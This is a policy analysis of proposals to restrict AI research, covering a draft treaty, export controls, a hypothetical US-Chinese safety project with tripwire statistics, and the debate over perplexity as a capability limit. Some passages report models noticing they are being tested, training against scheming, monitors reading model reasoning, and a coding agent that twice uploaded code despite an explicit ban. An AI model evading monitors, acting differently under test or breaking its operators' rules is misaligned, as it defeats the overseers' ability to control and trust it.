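Article VIII contains no exemption for safety research. Article IV, which sets the thresholds, lets the technical body make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, including supervised runs above 10^24 operations. Researchers could also keep studying existing models, 50 to 100 of which had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Much testing and interpretability work could continue.

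New training methods are the difficult case. The article restricts only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, but the drafters' notes would restrict any research that "advances AI capabilities or performance". RLHF would probably fall under the notes because of its side effects, but might not fall under the article. Small experiments would not be exempt. One of Chen and colleagues' half-hour experiments would take about 2 × 10^18 operations on an H100, a widely used AI chip, running at full speed. That is less than 1/5,000 of the level at which monitoring starts, so the technical body could act on such work only through Article VIII.

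Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that their limits on AI research may have to be broad. Their draft would also give governments new powers to monitor scientists and, as a last resort, permit sabotage and military strikes against forbidden projects. They answer that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. They also argue that no government would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction from any other technology.

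That argument depends on the estimated risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could reasonably reject the draft while agreeing with all of its technical reasoning.

American courts are another obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support classifying dangerous AI research but expect judges to treat classification as a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone hears it. Such orders are presumed unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Supporters of openness sometimes cite Daniel Bernstein, who challenged the encryption controls to publish his own program. A federal court agreed in 1996 that his code was speech,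 but Mark and Scher point out that the case set no binding precedent. They think the constitution probably protects algorithms but not weights, so Congress could more easily license the release of models than censor papers.

### Can anyone tell safety from capability in advance?

Much of the disagreement is about whether a reviewer can know, before a project starts, that it will improve safety without much improving capability. Those who would decide by research area think reviewers can know this for some subjects. Forethought relies on inspecting the trained system and the developer's aim. The draft agreement requires permission for any work reviewers do not recognise, on the assumption that they will often be unable to tell.

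Physicists once made this kind of judgement successfully. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The American physicists could see which number mattered because they already understood the route to a reactor. They were also lucky, since withholding the result would have achieved nothing if the Germans had measured correctly.

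Biologists have also classified experiments in advance. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on voluntary rules for combining genetic material from different organisms, and ruled out some experiments, such as copying toxin genes. The danger came from identifiable materials, so a scientist could tell from the plan whether the rules allowed an experiment. EcoHealth's hybrid viruses were harder to judge, because the dispute concerned an unexpected result.

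AI training methods look more like EcoHealth's viruses than like the toxin genes. A change in how people rate a model's answers contains no hazardous ingredient, and the gain in capability appears only when someone measures the trained model. Scher, the draft's first author, suggests in a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), that scientists register their plans beforehand, but acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to predict.

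Scher also offers a more concrete version of the line Forethought needs. An agreement could limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check both rules. The first would make models much worse at programming, one of the main things customers pay for. The problem with the second is that nobody can yet establish the most a model can do.

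The whitelist avoids the need for prediction by making researchers wait for approval. But a new safety method would not be on the list, so the rule would slow the most original safety work along with the most dangerous capability work. It would do less harm if the technical body reviewed proposals quickly, but one precedent is discouraging, since the American government took more than 14 months to replace the rules on virus research that it had suspended.

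### Could other countries check a ban on research?

Article IX of the draft agreement makes both national and international bodies responsible for checking compliance. Each government would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and receive reports from anyone who accidentally found a forbidden result. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who used to work on restricted topics, and the scientist's own government could watch for misconduct. They would also track those scientists' jobs and place auditors in organisations whose permitted work was hard to distinguish from prohibited work.

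Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because it involves few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could offer researchers money as well as threaten them. Scher and colleagues point to a centre set up in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapon scientists to do peaceful work.

Restrictions on research have a weak point, which is that the research needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of them. The draft agreement allows clusters of up to 16 such chips outside monitored sites, so a small team could repeat much of that work with equipment it would not have to declare.

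Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Informants and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find them. At declared companies, software could read code and experiment records and report only apparent violations to inspectors. Inspectors could also examine every large training run for unfamiliar methods. This check would not detect the research itself, but a team that had secretly found a new method could not use it on monitored chips without exposing it. Many promising ideas also fail at larger scale, so a secret team would eventually want more chips than it could easily hide.

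A ban would reduce research even without inspectors, because most researchers and companies obey the law. Scher guesses that it would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. Automation complicates the estimate. If AI systems do most of the research, tracking a few thousand people will achieve much less, because a secret project could copy its AI researchers. But governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people without raising the same objections about rights.

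The historical evidence on whether restrictions work is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons for about two decades. If a programme that large could stay hidden, a dozen people with a few chips could too. The encryption controls seem to have failed if their aim was to keep the knowledge secret forever, but Scher and colleagues cite them as a precedent for containment because they held back private development and use of encryption until 1996.

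Encryption controls lasted for decades while the main users were governments and a few large companies. They collapsed once millions of people wanted encryption products and could copy them. AI has already reached that second stage, so a ban on publishing methods would probably fail sooner than the encryption controls did. A ban on using new methods in large training runs is more promising because those runs need chips that inspectors can find.

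### Does delay help safety more than lost research hurts it?

Opponents of a slowdown argue that safety research depends on progress at the frontier. Researchers need capable models to study, because a method that works on a weak system may fail on a stronger one. They also hope to use capable models as research assistants. If so, halting capability research would also halt much of safety research.

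Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept the premise but reject the conclusion. They argue that if racing makes companies develop AI twice as fast, each generation of models lasts half as long before the next replaces it, so researchers have half the time to learn from it and use it. Less safety work then gets done at every level of capability, even though the field reaches each level sooner. They add that many safety tests are of little use if nobody can stop development after a bad result, and that laws and public debate can't simply speed up to match.

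The argument is stronger for slowing down than for stopping. Under a slowdown, researchers still get a stronger model to study every year or two, whereas under a halt they keep studying the same ones. They would probably learn a great deal at first, since nobody fully understands existing models, but they could not be sure the lessons applied to future systems. The calculation also depends on safety researchers continuing to work at the same rate. If Article VIII stopped a large part of their work, the extra time would be worth less.

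Scher and colleagues reject the hope that AI will solve alignment quickly. The first systems able to do alignment research may be too weak to solve the hardest problems, or may themselves be misaligned, and stronger systems would be more dangerous to build. They want a pause that could last decades and would end only after alignment researchers had spent years building a record of success and agreed on methods that work.

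In January 2012, scientists who were making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals began a shorter pause with a more modest aim. They agreed to stop for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year while governments reviewed the risks and safety measures. They knew what they were waiting for and could resume the same experiments afterwards. The draft agreement, by contrast, asks alignment researchers to prove that their methods will work on superintelligence, largely without training the more capable systems needed to test those methods.

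## How could a joint AI safety project be bounded in practice?

Governments have not agreed to anything like the draft treaty's limits on research, so two institutes that want to work together in late 2026 have to take their limits from existing law and their own contract.

### Joint work in late 2026

Government institutes cooperate mainly on testing. Ten of them, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, the network met in Seoul in July and completed its first guidance on evaluating models.

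The published limits on this work mostly protect the tests. The American institute, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked with the company Scale AI on a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy said the questions had to be new to the models, because models learn widely distributed tests. NIST, the institute's parent body, has a separate programme in which developers submit models and outsiders submit questions, and it promises that nobody will train a model on the test data (MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). Neither rule limits what the testers learn about getting better performance from a model.

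In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking skills (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Researchers at rival companies also sometimes publish together. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, also has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It measures which training pressures make an unwanted trait more common in a model, and covers training against scheming, the secret pursuit of a goal the developer did not intend.

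American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the more detailed published advice on limits concerns unofficial, or track II, dialogues. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) in effect list permitted topics. Participants could compare regulations, audits and possible causes of accidents. They could exchange technical details about safety methods that do little to advance AI capabilities, such as spotting anomalous behaviour or discouraging a model from seeking power. They could also share details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned AI system evade oversight. Guest and Williams gave RLHF as an example of a riskier method.

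They also warned that sensitive information can leak without anyone sharing a technique. Someone who explains where a company is investing may reveal how capable its systems are, or that the AI running a power grid is fragile. A limit on sharing methods would not prevent this.

Charitable funders pay for some of the measurement that limits on a joint project would need. In early 2025, the American funder Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better capability tests, arguing that commitments triggered by a model's abilities depend on measuring those abilities accurately.

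### The law that already applies

The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on dual-use exports, apply to conversations as well as shipments. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, this counts as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A visiting Chinese researcher may therefore need a licence to see a design that a Chinese colleague with American permanent residence can see without one.

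These rules do not cover published information, or fundamental research that scientists intend to publish and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions, so much academic AI work is exempt. However, a clause that lets a reviewer withhold a dangerous result is a restriction on publication, so a project that includes one may lose its exemption. Many training methods would need no licence even then, but lawyers would have to check the method, the recipient and the intended use.

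China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. It would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not accessing it through a website, app or programming interface. It would also exempt technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

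Both countries' rules are thus least restrictive for partners who use public models and publish everything, which is the opposite of what a worried funder might want. A joint project that depends on one of the newest closed models could also lose access to it through no fault of its own. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 and approved early access customer by customer.

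### Nine instruments

**Scope and whitelist.** The contract names the question and the permitted methods, and anything else needs new consent. This stops a project from expanding into neighbouring subjects, but it fails when a permitted method has unexpected side effects. Guest and Williams noted that interpretability research done for safety reasons seems to have contributed to models that can handle longer texts. As with the draft treaty's whitelist, waiting for consent also delays original ideas the most.

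A cap on model size and compute keeps the partners away from frontier-sized systems, but it goes out of date quickly. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. The article gives 10^26 as the threshold in California's and New York's laws on frontier models. Anthropic still needs enormous amounts of computing, but spends much of it on experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. A useful cap would therefore cover everything a project runs, including failed runs, and the partners would reset it every year.

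One partner can keep a model on its own servers and let another query it without sharing the weights, which is a kind of black-box transfer. Nobody can then copy the model directly, but a rival can still train a new model on its answers (distillation). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them. That estimate covers every channel, including published techniques and theft, so it doesn't show how much of the lead restricted access alone would protect. The arrangement also rules out research that has to retrain the model.

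Keeping a safety project's staff away from capability work reduces the know-how they can take elsewhere. Anthropic has announced a related rule that separates the work by time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on more capable successors, though safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety. Its author runs coding agents under written rules, and one agent twice uploaded code despite a ban in capital letters. Separate accounts and storage are harder to ignore than an instruction, but they don't stop researchers from taking what they remember to a new job.

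**Capability tests before and after the project** can reveal a side effect that no reviewer predicted, provided that the model has not seen the questions and still has room to improve. On MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that has not seen them cannot score much above 93 per cent (Understanding AI, a newsletter). GPT-4.1 had already reached 90.2 per cent, so the test would barely show any further improvement.

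**Tripwires.** A tripwire makes such a test binding. Companies already use a version in their safety frameworks, which name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. EcoHealth's tripwire showed that the choice of baseline and deadline matters a great deal. Even a well-drafted tripwire takes effect late, because the partners already know the method by the time the score rises.

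The partners could publish in stages, releasing a summary first and the full recipe later, or never. This slows the spread of a harmful technique but makes the findings harder to check. Anthropic redacted much of a review of its research speed by METR, an outside evaluation group. McCandlish defended the cuts because the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Partners could make the findings easier to check by showing the full text to a few outsiders who have no stake in the result.

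Outside reviewers keep the partners from being the only judges of their own results. They are much less useful if they depend on the people they review. NPR found this to be a common problem for AI evaluators, who work without uniform rules and have little bargaining power.

An expiry date forces someone to decide whether a project should continue. It fails if renewal becomes routine, or if the work moves to another budget, as American reprocessing research did after the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership ended. Confidentiality duties need to outlast the project, since the staff will still know what they learned.

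### A worked project

In a hypothetical project, an American and a Chinese institute want to test a training method meant to reduce deception. The method rewards a model for admitting that it has failed at a task or does not know an answer.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the method reduce false statements on an agreed set of deception tests? |
| Models | Three small models whose weights are already public |
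| Compute | 10^21 operations in total, including failed runs |
| Methods | The listed reward and minor variants, with written consent from both sides for anything else |
| Staff | Nobody who trains commercial models, during the project or for six months afterwards |
| Capability test | 1,000 questions, held and run by an institute in a third country |
| Tripwire | If a version's score exceeds the original model's by more than the limit, stop work on that version and report within 48 hours |
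| Publication | Deception results after a 60-day review, but training details of a version that tripped the limit only if the reviewers agree |
| Term | 12 months, with no automatic renewal |

The compute budget would cover about 500 of the half-hour runs that Chen and colleagues used. The budget is a tenth of the level at which monitoring of a single training run would start under the draft treaty.

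Choosing the tripwire's limit is harder. Say the original model gets 60 per cent of 1,000 questions right. Its score depends partly on which questions the testers draw, and the standard error, the usual size of that chance variation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The tripwire compares two scores, and if the testers draw fresh questions each time, both vary, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. A training method that adds nothing to the model's ability will then appear to add more than 2 points about 18 per cent of the time, and more than 5 points about 1 per cent.

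The obvious response is to choose the 5-point limit, but that misses real gains.

| True gain in capability | Chance of tripping a 2-point limit | Chance of tripping a 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1% |
| 3 points | 68% | 18% |
| 5 points | 92% | 50% |
| 8 points | over 99% | 92% |

With the looser limit, the project would continue after four out of five methods that truly added 3 points. That gain is not trivial, since GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o were only 2.3 points apart on MMLU, although both were close to that test's ceiling. With the tighter limit, the partners would face frequent false alarms. If they tried ten versions that added no points and tested each against a fresh baseline, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 86 per cent. After several of these, staff will start to look for reasons to ignore the next one.

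More questions would reduce both false alarms and missed gains. With 10,000 questions, a 2-point limit would produce a false alarm about 0.2 per cent of the time and catch a 3-point gain 93 per cent of the time. But good questions are expensive, and Scale's chemistry test, which experts wrote and reviewed, has only 600.

A cheaper improvement is to ask the model the same 1,000 questions before and after training. Questions it gets right both times or wrong both times then add no noise. If 10 per cent of its answers change between right and wrong, the standard error falls to about 1 point. The 2-point limit would then give a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time and catch a 3-point gain about 84 per cent of the time. This works only while the questions stay secret, so a third institute should hold them.

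This method could also hide a gain. A model that has learned to admit ignorance will guess less. On a test with four options per question, guesses are right a quarter of the time, so a model that stops guessing on 12 per cent of the questions loses 3 points, which would cancel a real 3-point improvement. The testers should require an answer to every question or record the admissions separately.

The baseline has to remain the original model. If the partners compared each version with the one before, four steps of 1.5 points would add up to 6 without any step reaching the limit. They would also have to decide how much to rely on small-model tests that show no capability gain. The safety gains in Chen and colleagues' work carried over to larger models, but a capability gain might appear only at the larger size.

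The deception scores also need some caution, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed and, contrary to what most people would expect, obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in practice, so the project could probably rank its versions correctly while getting the actual rate of deception wrong.

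If a version exceeded the limit, stopping would not erase what both institutes had learned. Even announcing that the project had stopped would show competitors that the method was worth trying, so the report should go to the reviewers first. The partners could also divide the work, with one institute designing the training and the other receiving only the trained model, but then the second could not check the first one's methods. Full sharing looks like the better choice for small public models and a modest budget, but probably not for anything near the frontier.

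### Which yardstick?

The example project uses a test score because that measure is simple. In late 2026, the largest AI companies were arguing about which measure to use for industry-wide limits, and much of that argument also applies to a small project.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model does as well, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm, and lower is better. On a test set of OpenAI's internal code, the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

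Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain threshold until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI then took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which recommends basing shared thresholds on perplexity "alongside other evaluations" and requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards before they pass each one.

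Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it reaches a ceiling more slowly than an ordinary benchmark. It might also alert developers to abilities that nobody has written a test for yet.

Pachocki conceded that one difficulty is comparing companies, because developers use different test data. Anthropic's published figures, which run from 0.313 down to 0.225, therefore cannot sensibly be compared with OpenAI's. Microsoft has shown that the problem can be solved. It ran one of its models on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same method of splitting text into tokens, and reported 0.819, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies that split text differently could report a score per byte instead.

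The proposal also set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Nor did it say who would verify the milestone, according to Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

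It misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that perplexity measures. 机器之心 reproduces his comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
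| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Pachocki had listed the same weakness, so the disagreement is about how much it matters.

Kaplan also objects that perplexity is easy to game. A developer could alter the last stage of pre-training to make the figure look worse, with little or no harm to the product. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so the developer would lose almost nothing. To look weak on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie.

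Kaplan also argued that a limit on pre-training would push companies to use smaller models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. As evidence, he cited four Claude models that went through post-training together. On an automated audit where lower scores are better, the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. He called this preliminary, partly because the largest was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pre-training can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepted that this happens but thought that the monitoring models would improve too.

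Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination is more convincing than perplexity alone, but a limit made of four measures needs a rule, written before the results are in, for what to do when they disagree.

Perplexity would be useless as the tripwire in the worked project. Both institutes would start from finished public models and change only the later training, so the original pre-trained model's perplexity would stay the same whatever the method did. Perplexity might work better as the cap on which models the project may use, because size and training compute become less reliable guides to a model's abilities each year, and a third institute could measure every candidate's perplexity on the same secret text. For the tripwire, the partners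 need a broad capability score taken after training, and probably a separate score for the ability they fear most, such as hacking.

### Who should judge renewal?

When the 12 months end, the project's staff should present the evidence, because they know the work best, but they should not vote on whether the project continues. A decision to stop would cost them their funding and perhaps their jobs, the same conflict of interest that the laboratories had in the pyroprocessing study. Tech Trenches similarly complains that Anthropic, after delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks, is the only one who decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

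The two institutes' directors are not much better placed, since they chose the project and would have to explain its failure. Commercial evaluators have conflicts of interest too, and even academics may, because AI companies are hiring them. Hashim reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science.

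A panel of five could work for a project of this size. Each government would appoint one member from outside the institutes, ideally someone who deals with export controls or security. A third-country institute would supply two technical reviewers, and the fifth member would be a safety researcher whose field competes for the same funding. The partners would fix the panel's pay before the project began, and its members would promise not to work for either institute for two years. They would see the raw scores and the code but could not publish them. Renewal would need four votes out of five, so two members could end the project by voting against it.

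The panel should apply criteria that the partners wrote down at the start. For this project, the criteria might be that false statements fall by at least a quarter on deception tests the staff had never seen, that the staff never miss the reporting deadline, and that every run has complete records. Tripping a limit shouldn't count against the staff if they reported it on time, or the next team will report late.

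Outsiders may lack the skill to judge such work. Few people understand how deception arises in training, and many of them already work for the companies. The online essay *we need 3rd party training run assessments* suggests that outside specialists could pool this expertise and serve several developers, which would also make them less dependent on any one developer. Until such a group exists, the panel would have to borrow people from institutes like the network's members.

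Independent reviewers are also biased towards refusal. People will blame them if a project they renewed does harm, but hardly anyone will notice if they prevent a safety method from being developed. The contract could therefore require the panel to publish a statement of what would be lost by ending the project, even when it withholds the technical results.
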